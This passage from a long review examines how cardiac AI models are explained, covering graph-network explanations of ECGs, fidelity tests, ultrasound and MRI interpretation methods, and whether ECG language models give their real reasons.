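Recall is the share of a group that the network classified correctly. SHIP is a population study in north-eastern Germany that Maurer and colleagues used as an outside test. They cite two earlier graph networks that reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.91 on the five-class task, but they aimed for a reproducible program rather than the highest score.

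For the location model, GNNExplainer scored leads V1, V2 and V3 highest in anteroseptal infarction, where the textbook leads are V1 to V4. In inferior infarction, where the textbook leads are II, III and aVF, it scored III, II and aVR highest. The match is good but not complete. For normal ECGs, the scores were spread more evenly. Maurer and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to "rely on physiologically meaningful features".

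One comparison does suggest that the scores depend on the network. The five-class model has the same architecture and links, but for anteroseptal infarction it gave its highest scores to leads III and aVR instead of V1 to V3. If the scores had followed only the graph's layout or the ECG's shape, the two models would have produced similar patterns.

That result is awkward for the five-class model, because its highest scores went to III and aVR for inferior infarction as well. An anteroseptal infarction shows mainly in the chest leads, so a cardiologist would think the model was relying on the wrong leads. It may have been, since a model that only has to report "infarction" doesn't need the location, and this one classified 121 of 544 infarctions as normal. Alternatively, GNNExplainer may have picked III and aVR regardless of which mixture of leads the model used, because those two contain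 all the information in the limb leads.

Maurer and colleagues offer a clinical reason for the high score of aVR in inferior infarction. Other researchers have linked a raised ST segment in aVR to cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can no longer pump enough blood. But the training labels covered only the location of the infarction, so the network was not trained to detect signs of shock. Duplicated information in the limb leads is a simpler explanation.

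The explanations also covered only correct predictions. In SHIP, that left out 248 of 673 people, including about 160 healthy people whom the network had classified as having an infarction. (The paper's discussion gives the recall for healthy people as 0.24, but its 425 correct predictions fit the 0.32 in its table.) About half of the network's inferior-infarction predictions in SHIP were wrong. A developer would want to know which leads contributed to those false alarms. One possible cause is that QRS complexes were longer in SHIP than in PTB-XL, and explaining the errors might have shown whether that mattered.

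The lead patterns for infarction in SHIP closely resembled those in PTB-XL. Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on stable features, though they acknowledge that it did not guarantee good performance. The similarity is less surprising because the explanations cover only the cases in each dataset that the network classified correctly. A hospital that used these patterns to decide whether the network would work on its own patients would have had no warning that the network would misclassify two thirds of healthy people.

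The published patterns are averages over all the patients in a class, so V1 could have the highest average even if GNNExplainer highlighted V1 in some patients, V5 in others and III in the rest. The study doesn't report how much the explanations varied between patients. It also doesn't test how the network's output changes when the highlighted leads are missing, so its comparison with textbook leads measures only the plausibility of the explanations, not their faithfulness to the network.

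The same is true of two other ECG graphs. The conference abstract *XAI Interpretation of Graph Neural Network Models* (Maurer, Hempel and colleagues, 2025), from the Göttingen group, reports an AUROC of 0.989 for detecting bundle branch block. GNNExplainer highlighted the QRS complex in V1 to V6, where a cardiologist would look, but again only for correct predictions. Multiplying by a mask changes tall waves the most, so this result has the same ambiguity that Gumpfer and colleagues found in heat maps of bundle branch block.

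*Versatile and Risk-Sensitive Cardiac Diagnosis via Graph-Based ECG Signal Representation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes VARS, which learns the links between time segments from the data instead of fixing them in advance. It computes an attention score for each pair of segments and discards the weakest 75% of the connections. A built-in module then scores the remaining links and selects a subgraph as the explanation. To check these explanations, clinicians marked the most important interval in each of 5,000 ECGs, and Wang and colleagues counted a match whenever the module's top segment overlapped it. They call the explanations "faithful", but agreement with clinicians is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. Overlap is also a generous criterion, because a randomly chosen segment will sometimes meet it, and more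 often as the allowed tolerance widens.

### Deleting the subgraph, or keeping nothing else

Fidelity tests compare the network's output for the full graph G with its output after somebody has removed the explanation S, or removed everything else. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) gives the two formulas as averages over many graphs:

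Fidelity⁺ = average of [p(G) − p(G without S)]

Fidelity⁻ = average of [p(G) − p(S alone)]

Here p is the probability of the class the network originally predicted. A high Fidelity⁺ means the explanation was necessary for the prediction, and a Fidelity⁻ near zero means it was sufficient. Suppose the network gives a patient a 90% probability of anteroseptal infarction, and the explanation is leads V1 to V3. Without those leads the probability falls to 35%, so Fidelity⁺ is 0.55. With only those leads it is 80%, so Fidelity⁻ is 0.10.

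Some researchers combine Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻ into one score. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) subtracts Fidelity⁻ from Fidelity⁺, which gives 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 here. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes the characterisation score, which is the harmonic mean of Fidelity⁺ and 1 − Fidelity⁻. With equal weights, it is 2 × 0.55 × 0.90 / (0.55 + 0.90), or 0.68.

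As with heat maps, these figures need to be compared with the results of random removal. A low Fidelity⁺ can also be misleading, because if leads II, III and aVF are removed from an ECG, a network could in principle recover all three from I and aVR.

### Two meanings of "removing" a link

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that software can remove a link in two ways. Structural deletion takes the link out of the graph, and the network recalculates every weight that depends on it. Message suppression leaves the link in place but sets its message to zero.

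In a GCN like the one in xGNN4MI, deleting a link and suppressing its message give different results. Deleting the link from III to II leaves lead II with seven links instead of eight, which raises the weight of the message from aVL from 0.125 to 1/√(7 × 8) = 0.134. The output may therefore change partly because the other messages have become stronger. With message suppression, the weight of the message from aVL stays at 0.125.

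Di Mauro and colleagues used a graph version of Integrated Gradients to rank links by importance, once for each kind of removal, and then measured the fidelity of both rankings under both kinds. They tested 11 combinations of dataset and network, all with network types for which the two kinds of removal differ. In ten, how the two rankings compared in fidelity depended on the kind of removal used in the test, and in nine, each ranking did better under the kind used to build it. For a simpler network that adds up its messages without weighting them, the two kinds gave the same results, as expected mathematically. A GCN's fidelity score thus depends partly on how the tester removes links, and a developer could choose the method that gives the explanation a higher score.

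They also tested GNNExplainer. When they ran it several times on the same graph from different random starts, the rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, they could not confirm that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation, eight times the number that Maurer and colleagues describe as typical. None of the datasets contained ECGs, and they treat this part of the study as exploratory. If the same happens with ECG graphs, a doctor who ran the explanation twice for one patient could get two different sets of leads, and averages over hundreds of patients would hide the difference.

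### A graph unlike any in training

Like the disturbance tests of heat maps, fidelity tests give the network unfamiliar inputs. This problem is worse for xGNN4MI than for many other graph networks. Molecules vary in shape, so a network for molecules is trained on graphs of different sizes and layouts. All of xGNN4MI's training graphs had the same 300 nodes and 1,138 links, so any subgraph is unlike the graphs it was trained on.

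One remedy is to train a second network for the test. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predictions about missing links in databases of facts, describes training this network on graphs with links dropped at random, so that incomplete graphs resemble its training data. Di Mauro and colleagues cite another method, GInX-Eval, which retrains the network on the altered graphs. Both methods make the test fairer but change what it measures. If a retrained network can make the diagnosis without V1 to V3, the other leads contain enough information for it, but the original network may still have depended on V1 to V3.

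Masking can also leave the graph intact and change only the node features. The polynomial-framework study replaces the features of masked nodes by shuffling features within the same graph, then averages the output over ten shuffles. On an ECG graph, this would keep every link in place and leave real voltages in every node. Shuffling patches within one lead would achieve little, because the signs of an infarction recur in every beat, so the voltages would have to move between leads. The result would still be an impossible ECG, with a chest-lead trace labelled as a limb lead.

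### Planted answers and benchmark scores

In some benchmarks, researchers decide in advance which part of the graph matters. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "house" shapes of five nodes each to a random graph of 300 nodes and labelled each node by its position in a house. The links of the house were the correct explanation. On four such datasets, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than explanations based on gradients or on the attention weights of a graph attention network, and 43.0% more accurate on the hardest dataset. This is also evidence against reading attention weights as explanations.

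A planted answer tests an explainer fairly only if the network has learned to use it. In one of Di Mauro and colleagues' datasets, the label depended on the distance between two house-shaped subgraphs, and the correct explanation included the path between them. Two-layer networks classified 62% of the graphs correctly, while five-layer networks classified all of them correctly. An explainer that highlighted the whole path for a two-layer network would score well even though the network had not learned to use it.

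High fidelity scores can mislead too. Di Mauro and colleagues cite work by Azzolin and others, published in 2026, that constructed explanations which score well without explaining the model. Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed:

- *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) scored links by their gradients for eight methods of training graph models on eight datasets. For only a few of the methods did removing the highest-scoring links consistently do more damage than removing random ones. The tasks involved classifying single nodes, so the result may not carry over to whole ECGs.
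- De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, generate counterfactual graphs with a method called XPlore, which can add links and change node features as well as delete links. On 18 benchmarks, it improved on earlier methods by up to 56.3% in validity and 52.8% in fidelity. They acknowledge that it reduces the problem of unfamiliar graphs without solving it. For molecules, the altered graph may also break the rules of chemistry.
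- Sadeghi, Hajati and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration*, reviewed 26 biomedical studies and found that few used explanation methods designed for graphs. They then compared four methods on one Alzheimer's dataset. SHAP and sensitivity analysis highlighted a broader range of known disease pathways, while gradients and graph masking highlighted other metabolic and transport processes. Sadeghi and colleagues call these strengths complementary, but such differences could also mean that some of the methods were wrong about what the model used.

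### Which tests an ECG graph allows

The code for xGNN4MI and the PTB-XL recordings are both public, so outside researchers could test its explanations without collecting new data. The easiest test would be to run GNNExplainer on each patient from ten random starts and report how often the same leads rank highest. They could also run it on the network's wrong predictions and repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues' survey of graph explainers lists the random-weights check, and Arends and colleagues applied it to heat maps.

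A fidelity test needs more care with the limb leads because they depend on one another. If a researcher replaced lead III with a healthy person's but kept I and II, III would no longer equal II minus I. No ECG machine could produce that recording, and the network might react to the contradiction. The chest leads have no such constraint, so the claim about V1 to V3 is easier to test. The researcher could replace those three leads with leads from a healthy person with a similar heart rate, aligned beat by beat, and compare the fall in probability with the fall after replacing three other chest leads. For inferior infarction, the researcher could alter leads I and II and recalculate the other four limb leads. This would test the limb leads as a group but not the specific claim about aVR.

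Developers could also prepare the network for missing leads by blanking out random leads during training. An ECG with three leads missing would then resemble the network's training data, and the network tested would be the same one that doctors used. It might also cope better with a loose electrode.

Researchers could also plant a known answer by raising the ST segment in V2 and V3 in a random half of normal ECGs and training the network to detect the change. If the network's accuracy showed that it had learned the sign, a faithful explanation should highlight V2 and V3. To imitate the invented hospital, they could add mains ripple to every infarction recording. An explanation that still mainly highlighted the textbook leads would have failed.

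### A family as a graph

The nodes of a graph can also be people. Wharrie, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing personalized effects of family information on disease risk*, used Finnish health records covering more than 7 million people to predict whether a patient would develop one of five diseases within ten years. They cite coronary artery disease as an example of a condition where family history is hard to assess because genes, environment and lifestyle all contribute.

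Each patient's graph contains the patient and relatives up to the third degree, such as first cousins. Each node holds a relative's age, sex and diagnoses year by year, and each link represents how closely two people are related. A recurrent network, which processes data in time order, summarizes each person's history, and a graph network combines the histories across the family. The model merges the result with the patient's own records.

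Wharrie and colleagues explained the predictions with GNNExplainer, which scored the importance of relatives and their medical features. Privacy rules barred them from publishing individual results, so they averaged the scores by type of relative, such as parent or sibling. A doctor could follow such an explanation more easily than one about the link between ECG leads III and aVR, because she can ask a patient whether his mother had a heart attack.

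The family graph has the same problem with duplicated information, since relatives often share illnesses and habits. If a patient's mother and aunt both had heart disease, GNNExplainer might keep only the mother, and the patient could wrongly conclude that his aunt's illness doesn't matter. Wharrie and colleagues report that the features their model identified were better predictors of disease than those from a standard epidemiological method. This suggests that the features carry information about risk, but a feature can predict disease well even if the network didn't use it.

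## How are models that read heart images explained?

A cardiologist can see the ventricle in an ultrasound or MRI scan, so she can compare an explanation with the anatomy. An ECG gives her no such picture. How much she can check depends on what the software shows her:

| Design | What the clinician sees | What she can check | What she can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on video frames | Which frames count most | Whether they fall at the right moments of the heartbeat | What the network took from those frames |
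| Points on the ventricle wall | An outline and the volumes computed from it | Whether the outline follows the wall | Any estimate that bypasses the outline |
| Generated hearts | A heart that changes step by step towards a disease | Whether the change fits the disease | Whether the model responded to all of the change |
| Swapped segments | A scan containing part of another patient's heart | Which swaps changed the result | Whether the result changed only because the parts fit badly |

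### EchoGNN: weights on video frames

*EchoGNN* (Mokhtari, Tsang and colleagues, 2022) treats an ultrasound video as a graph. Each of 64 frames is a node, and every pair of frames is linked in both directions, giving 4,032 links. EchoGNN computes the weights of these links for each video, whereas in the ECG graph xGNN4MI the layout fixed them.

A convolutional network first turns each frame s into a list of numbers, hₛ. Three small networks, f₁, f₂ and f₃, then work out the weight of the link from frame k to frame s:

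uₖₛ = f₁(hₖ, hₛ)

vₛ = f₂(Σₖ uₖₛ)

aₖₛ = sigmoid(f₃(vₖ, vₛ))

The first step compares two frames, the second combines all the comparisons that involve frame s, and the third gives the link a weight between 0 and 1. One further step gives each frame its own weight, wₛ. The frames then exchange messages along the weighted links for three rounds, and the model averages the results:

g = Σⱼ wⱼHⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

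Here Hⱼ is what frame j holds after the messages. A final small network turns g into an ejection fraction.

Mokhtari and colleagues tested EchoGNN on 1,277 videos from the public Stanford collection used to train the EchoNet-Dynamic network. EchoGNN's mean error was 4.45 percentage points, nearly the same as the 4.46 of an earlier network. It has 1.7 million parameters, compared with 31.5 million in the earlier network.

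The weights serve as the explanation. In 1,173 of the videos they followed the heartbeat, with high values between end-diastole, when the ventricle is fullest, and end-systole, when it is smallest. Cardiologists measure the ejection fraction from these two moments. In a thesis on the model, Mokhtari (2023) describes software that finds them by adding up the weights of the links leaving each frame and marking the frames above a threshold. The first frame of each marked block is the estimate for end-diastole, and the last is the estimate for end-systole. On average, these estimates were 3.68 and 4.15 frames away from the labelled frames, respectively.

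In the other 104 videos, the weights were spread more evenly. The examples show a cropped ventricle or an unusual zoom, and Mokhtari and colleagues suggest that an expert should look at such videos. Picking out videos for review may be the most practical use of the weights, but the published accuracy figures don't separate the two groups, so it is unclear whether the estimates were worse for these videos.

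The agreement with the cardiologist's two moments is weaker evidence than it looks. Mokhtari and colleagues write that the model found them without direct supervision, but in a pretraining step they taught the network to give the labelled frames higher weights. The model may simply have kept that weighting. Leaving out the pretraining step raised the error only from 4.45 to 4.59, and they don't report where the weights fell in that version.

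The model uses the weights in its calculation, so they reflect how it works more closely than a heat map computed afterwards. But they still don't show how much each frame contributed. Suppose frame 10 shows the fullest ventricle and has a frame weight of 0, while frame 11 has a weight of 1 and receives a strong message from frame 10. The estimate then depends on frame 10, although a display of frame weights highlights only frame 11. A doctor would have to read the link weights as well, and even those don't fully separate the frames' contributions, because the convolutional network mixes neighbouring frames before any weights are computed.

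### Do ejection-fraction models need those two frames?

Researchers could test the weights by replacing the highly weighted frames and measuring how much the estimate changes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, ran a similar test on two other networks, a convolutional one and a transformer. They filled the area containing the ventricle in each frame with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. As a control, they did the same to an equal area outside the ventricle.

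Replacing the ventricle moved the convolutional network's estimate six times as far as the control did, but the transformer's only twice as far. The heat maps differed much less, overlapping the ventricle at 4.20 times chance for the convolutional network and 3.55 times for the transformer. In 62% of the transformer's cases, replacing either the ventricle or the area marked by the heat map did not move the estimate appreciably, so a heat map on the ventricle would have reassured a cardiologist without good reason.

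When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that experts had traced, the transformer's estimate changed no more than it did with the control. Its heat maps gave those two frames no more weight than the others. An ejection-fraction model can therefore work without the exact frames a cardiologist would choose, though EchoGNN may behave differently because its pretraining favoured those frames. The transformer may still have used the moments when the ventricle is fullest and smallest, since the frames just before and after show almost the same volume. To test whether either model relies on those moments, researchers would have to replace a run of frames around each one and compare the effect with that of replacing a run elsewhere.

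Han and Kim acknowledge that their method would count a network as not using the ventricle if the network worked out the ventricle's size from the surrounding muscle.

### EchoGraphs: an outline the doctor can correct

*Light-weight spatio-temporal graphs for segmentation and ejection fraction prediction in cardiac ultrasound* (Thomas, Gilbert and Ben-Yosef, 2022) uses points on the inner wall of the left ventricle as the nodes of its graph. A convolutional network summarises the video, and the graph network turns the summary into the coordinates of about 40 points at end-diastole and again at end-systole. Links join neighbouring points on the wall. They also join each point at end-diastole to the same point at end-systole, which helps keep the two outlines consistent.

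Software can compute a volume from each outline by treating the ventricle as a stack of thin discs. It then divides the difference between the two volumes by the larger one to get the ejection fraction. A doctor who sees that an outline cuts through the muscle can move a point and recompute the result. She can see whether a point is in the right place, but not why the network put it there.

The model, called EchoGraphs, also has a second output, which goes straight from the video summary to an ejection fraction. Thomas and colleagues call it a black box. They compared the versions on single heartbeats from 1,264 patients, with the two key frames already marked:

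| Version | Mean error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Computed from the points | 4.66 |
| Direct estimate, trained together with the points | 4.01 |
| Direct estimate, trained without the points | 4.28 |

The readable version is 0.65 points worse, which is small compared with the 7% to 13% difference between human observers that Thomas and colleagues cite.

If a hospital displayed the more accurate direct estimate next to the outline, the outline would explain a different number, since moving one of its points would not change the direct estimate. The doctor could still use the outline as a check. If the direct estimate is 35% and the outline gives 52%, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both outputs start from the same video summary and can share its mistakes.

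The same split appears in a newer model that its developers call a "white box". The model, described in *Interpretable and backpropagation-free Green Learning for efficient multi-task echocardiographic segmentation and classification* (Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the usual trained filters with simple linear ones that people can inspect. It outlines the ventricle and sorts patients into three bands of ejection fraction with 94.3% accuracy. But a separate set of boosted decision trees chooses the band from the filter outputs, not from the outline, so a doctor could approve the outline and still not know how the model chose the band.

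### Why outlines don't make the estimate better

Although doctors compute the ejection fraction from outlines, Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026) found in *The segmentation ceiling* that giving a network the outline did not improve its estimate.

Their explanation starts from how errors in the outline carry over. The typical ventricle that holds 142 millilitres when full and 47 after contracting has an ejection fraction of 67%. If the software draws the smaller volume 10% too large, the result falls to about 64%. If it draws both volumes 10% too large, the errors cancel and the result stays at 67%. In a weak heart that goes from 200 to 140 millilitres, a 10% error in the smaller volume lowers the result from 30% to 23%. Outlines are therefore least reliable in the patients for whom the ejection fraction matters most. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues put this into a formula:

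σ(EF) = (1 − EF) × σ(outline) × √(2(1 − ρ))

Here σ(outline) is the typical relative error of the outlined area, and ρ is the correlation between the errors at end-diastole and end-systole. They measured an area error of 13.8% and a correlation of 0.52 for a standard outlining network. At an ejection fraction of 60%, these values give an error of 0.4 × 13.8 × 0.98, or about 5.4 points. Their direct network had a mean error of about 4.1 points, so they conclude that outlines could help only if their area error were about 10.5% or less.

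That threshold compares a standard deviation (5.4 points) with a mean absolute error (4.1 points), which is normally smaller for the same set of mistakes. The direct network's comparable figure is its root mean squared error, which is also about 5.4 points. With that figure, the break-even is nearly 14%, which the outlining network already reaches. The formula also uses areas, while the ejection fraction depends on volumes, whose errors are larger, so the true threshold is uncertain.

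The experiments are stronger evidence. When Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues gave the network the computed outline as an extra input, R², the share of variation in ejection fraction it explained, fell from 0.803 to 0.766. Three other ways of emphasizing the ventricle's size or the two key frames gave 0.773 to 0.792. Expert outlines raised R² to about 0.97, but only because the correct ejection fractions had been computed from those same outlines.

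Thomas and colleagues' network improved when it learned the outline and the ejection fraction together. But it used only 16 frames of one heartbeat, so it may have benefited more than a network that averages over a whole video.

Despite the negative result, outlines are still useful for explanation, because an ejection fraction computed from an outline is about as accurate as many direct estimates and the doctor can check it. But a strong video network evidently doesn't need the outline, so there is no reason to assume that an outline displayed beside its estimate shows how the network reached that estimate.

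### From a healthy heart to a diseased one

An outline can explain a volume measurement, but some diseases change the heart's shape in ways that volume doesn't capture. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease, the heart muscle thickens, often unevenly. Biffi, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Interpretable Anatomical Features Through Deep Generative Models*, trained a variational autoencoder on three-dimensional models of the left ventricle's muscle, which software had extracted from MRI scans. The autoencoder compresses each heart, at end-diastole and end-systole together, into 64 latent factors. A small classifier, trained at the same time, uses those factors to separate patients from healthy volunteers.

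To see what the classifier responds to, Biffi and colleagues start from a healthy heart and move its factors in small steps in the direction that most increases the probability of disease:

μ ← μ + 0.1 × ∂y/∂μ

Here μ is the list of factors and y is the classifier's output for the disease. The decoder draws the heart after each step. In the paper's example, the muscle grew heavier, the cavity shrank, and the septum thickened more than the rest of the wall, which is the typical pattern of the disease. Halfway along, where the classifier was undecided, the heart looked normal when full but too thick when contracted. A cardiologist can compare these changes with what she knows.

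The classifier was right for all 200 hearts in the main test and for 36 of 40 from a public collection. Three of the four mistakes were on scans that didn't cover the whole ventricle. The choice of people may partly explain the high accuracy. The patients were 57 years old on average and 27% were women, while the volunteers were 41 and 55% were women. Age and sex also affect the shape of the heart, so part of the drawn change could come from ageing rather than disease. The model has some protection against the kind of artefact that fooled the invented hospital, because it receives only the shape of the muscle. A scanner's peculiarities can affect it only by distorting that shape.

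A year later, in *Explainable Anatomical Shape Analysis through Deep Hierarchical Generative Models*, Biffi, Cerrolaza and colleagues (2019) listed three weaknesses of the first method. Its factors mixed signs of disease with other differences between hearts, the walk from healthy to diseased had no obvious stopping point, and each walk described only one person. Their new autoencoder arranges its factors in levels. The classifier uses only the two factors at the top, and the lower levels handle the remaining variation in shape. A doctor can therefore see each patient as a point on a two-dimensional plot, next to the groups of healthy and diseased hearts, and the decoder can draw a typical heart for each group.

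The heart's movement can also be a sign of disease. In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder and a classifier on outlines from all 50 frames of a heartbeat, to detect coronary artery disease in UK Biobank participants. They then looked inside the classifier for familiar measurements, such as the peak rate at which the ventricle fills. For each one, they selected from a separate group the 1,000 people with the highest values and the 1,000 with the lowest. A linear model found the direction in the classifier's internal numbers that separated the two sets. If moving in that direction raises the predicted risk, the classifier is sensitive to the measurement.

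Slow filling raised the predicted risk in 99.6% of test cases, slow ejection in 88.8% and a low ejection fraction in 78.2%. Weak filling by the atria raised it in 58.2%, close to the 50% that an irrelevant direction might give. A concept's direction can also pick up other differences between the two sets of people. Filling slows with age, for example, so the 99.6% may partly reflect features of older hearts that the classifier has learned.

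The classifier's AUROC was 0.78. A version trained on the MRI images themselves reached 0.81, but its decoded images were too blurred to interpret. *Attri-VAE* (2022) also attaches a classifier to an autoencoder's factors and mentions similar work on predicting which patients will respond to a pacemaker treatment for heart failure.

### Ultrasound clips with a chosen ejection fraction

Diffusion models avoid much of the blur. Tupu and colleagues describe some that generate ultrasound videos with a chosen ejection fraction. Researchers could use such models to explain a network by generating the same heart at ejection fractions of 60%, 45% and 30% and tracking how the network's estimate changes.

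A cardiologist could trace the ventricle in each generated clip and check whether the heart contracts as weakly as the researchers asked for. This would show whether the generator weakened the contraction or only imitated the look of a sick heart. Human tracing matters because a network trained on the same videos as the generator might share its errors.

Tracing the chamber would not reveal everything else the generator changed. Weak ventricles are often enlarged, so a generator that learned from ordinary patients would probably enlarge the chamber as it weakened the beat. If a network's estimate then fell, it might have been responding only to the size. Researchers could test this by keeping the full volume at, for example, 140 millilitres and changing only the contracted volume, from 56 for an ejection fraction of 60% to 98 for 30%. If the network responds to the contraction itself, its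 estimate should still fall by about 30 points.

### MiMICRI: parts of other people's hearts

Like the programs that copy segments between ECGs, *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaces part of a patient's MRI scan with the same part of someone else's, so it needs no generator. The user chooses among three segments: the cavity of the left ventricle, its muscle, and the cavity of the right ventricle. The user can also restrict the donors to people of a similar age or weight. The software lines up the centres of the two segments and copies the pixels across in every frame. If the network's diagnosis changes, the new scan is a counterfactual.

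Guo and colleagues tried this on a network that detects high blood pressure. They paired each of 21 scans that the network had labelled as high blood pressure with each of 79 that it had not, and swapped segments between the two scans in both directions. With seven possible combinations of segments to swap, this gave 23,226 altered scans.

| Replaced segments | Scans whose diagnosis changed |
|---|---|
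| Left ventricle's muscle | 0% |
| Left and right cavities | 14.2% |
| Right cavity | 14.9% |
| Left cavity | 15.7% |
| Left cavity and muscle | 19.3% |
| Muscle and right cavity | 23.0% |
| All three | 23.6% |

They conclude that the network has correctly learned to link features of the heart with high blood pressure. But the last row shows that more than three quarters of the diagnoses stayed the same even when the software replaced all three segments with those of a person in the opposite group. The network may have relied largely on the rest of the scan, such as fat around the chest and abdomen, which is more common in people with high blood pressure. One of the two experts who evaluated the software raised this possibility, saying that if a model looked only at fat, it wouldn't matter whose heart was in the picture. The network was also a poor choice to explain because its AUROC was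 only 0.65.

The zero for the muscle is odd, because a thickened wall is one of the first things doctors look for in severe high blood pressure. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the method, since the muscle encloses the cavity and the software can't properly exchange one without changing the other. The network may instead have ignored wall thickness, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

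The experts were a pediatric cardiologist with nine years' experience and a data scientist who had recently moved from brain to heart imaging. They saw the software in three online meetings of about an hour each. Both found it easier to interpret than existing methods. The data scientist said it required less technical knowledge than Grad-CAM, and liked that it also produced swaps that didn't change the diagnosis. The cardiologist wanted to try specific combinations, such as a small left ventricle with an enlarged right one, and insisted on comparing patients with similar clinical characteristics.

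The cardiologist's main concern was that some of the recombined hearts could not exist. One had a double wall in the right ventricle, and another had its parts out of order. "That's not what a real person looks like," he said of such images. Guo and colleagues had already checked the scans for realism by running their outlining software on a random set of them. The software recognised the swapped parts well, so this check passed images that the cardiologist rejected.

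The cardiologist thought that a double wall might not disturb the outlining software but would probably affect a network that reads the whole image. Some of the changed diagnoses may therefore be caused by badly joined hearts. Guo and colleagues could estimate how many by swapping segments between patients with the same diagnosis, where a change would be more likely to come from the join. Adjusting the surrounding tissue would make the hearts more realistic, but the software would then change more than the chosen segment, and the doctor could no longer be sure which change had affected the diagnosis.

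## When a language model explains an ECG, does the text give its real reasons?

With heat maps, altered ECGs and recombined hearts, the doctor has to work out what the model responded to. A language model gives a reason in words, for example "left bundle branch block, because the QRS complex is wide". This is easier to read than a heat map, but even a fluent, medically correct explanation can have nothing to do with how the model reached the diagnosis. In recent tests, ECG language models used the recording for their diagnoses, but many of the findings in their explanations were wrong. Researchers have rarely checked whether a diagnosis depended on the finding given in the text.

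### From a trace to a sentence

An ECG language model usually has three parts. An encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers. A small connecting network, the projector, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the reading one fragment at a time. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one encoder for the voltages and another for a picture of the ECG, each with its own projector.

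During training, the model sees an ECG together with a written reading, and the software adjusts the parameters to lower this loss:

loss = −Σₙ log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, ECG)

Here wₙ is the nth fragment of the reading. If the reading begins with "atrial fibrillation" and the model gives "fibrillation" a probability of 0.6 after "atrial", that word adds 0.51 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The model can lower the loss by using the ECG or by learning which words tend to follow each other. For example, "the QRS complex is wide" is likely to follow "left bundle branch block, because" whatever the ECG looks like.

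### ECG-GPT writes reports, not reasons

Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2026) present ECG-GPT, a model that reads images of ECGs, in *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*. It joins an image encoder to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on 2.9 million ECGs recorded at Yale's hospitals between 2000 and 2022, each paired with its diagnosis statement. They drew the traces in four layouts so the model could handle different printouts.

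They then tested it on 4.1 million ECGs, 250,589 from other Yale patients and the rest from elsewhere, including Brazil, Germany and the UK. Software searched each generated statement for 26 conditions. Accuracy on the Yale test set was between 93% and 99% for every condition, but accuracy can be high for a rare condition even if the model always misses it. Only about 0.7% of the ECGs showed an acute heart attack, so a model that never mentioned one would be right more than 99% of the time.

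| Condition (Yale test set) | Share of cases that ECG-GPT reported | Share of its reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 94% | 91% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 86% | 85% |
| Premature atrial beats | 62% | 77% |
| Acute heart attack | 71% | 26% |

ECG-GPT's AUROC for atrial fibrillation was 0.92. Because a statement either mentions a condition or doesn't, this AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and it can't be compared directly with the AUROC of a classifier that outputs a probability. Results elsewhere were mostly similar, but some were worse. For example, on ECG images from a Houston hospital, only 14% of the ECGs on which ECG-GPT reported premature ventricular beats had them according to the reference.

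Khunte and colleagues also used a second language model to score how similar whole statements were in meaning. At Yale, generated and reference statements had a median similarity of 0.90, against 0.73 for random pairs. In Houston the medians were 0.81 and 0.77, so a generated statement was barely closer to the right patient's reference than to another patient's.

ECG-GPT doesn't explain its diagnoses. Half of the statements it was trained on have 81 characters or fewer, about enough for "sinus tachycardia with left bundle branch block and left axis deviation". A doctor can check each item against the trace, but the statement doesn't give the evidence for the bundle branch block. Most of ECG-GPT's output is at level 0 on the six-level scale that Arends and colleagues proposed.

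### Findings, justifications and computations

When a model does give reasons, it is easy to confuse a finding, a justification and the computation that produced the diagnosis. "The QRS complex lasts 150 milliseconds" describes a finding, which anyone can check with a ruler. "This is left bundle branch block because the QRS complex lasts 150 milliseconds" justifies a diagnosis, and a cardiologist can judge whether the argument is sound. The computation is a long series of multiplications inside the network, which nobody can check by measuring the ECG or judging the argument. At the invented hospital, a language model trained on the staff's reports would never have seen a sentence about mains ripple, so it would almost certainly justify its alarms with a wide QRS complex, even if the ripple had triggered them.

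A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the diagnosis can't have influenced it. Reasons that come before it could have, but the diagnosis may already have been determined before the model wrote them.

Some systems use one model to make the diagnosis and another to explain it. In *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a convolutional network makes the diagnosis, and a language model writes the report from the ECG image, the network's output and a Grad-CAM heat map. The language model also receives a guide based on textbooks and clinical guidelines, which should make its wording more accurate. But the heat map is its only information about what the network used, and in the Utrecht tests, Grad-CAM mostly marked points that the tested network did not need.

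The training text is also a problem. Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* that the explanations in many training sets come from a general language model that received the diagnosis and a machine-generated report, but typically not the ECG. A model trained on these explanations learns to justify a diagnosis without learning to find evidence for it.

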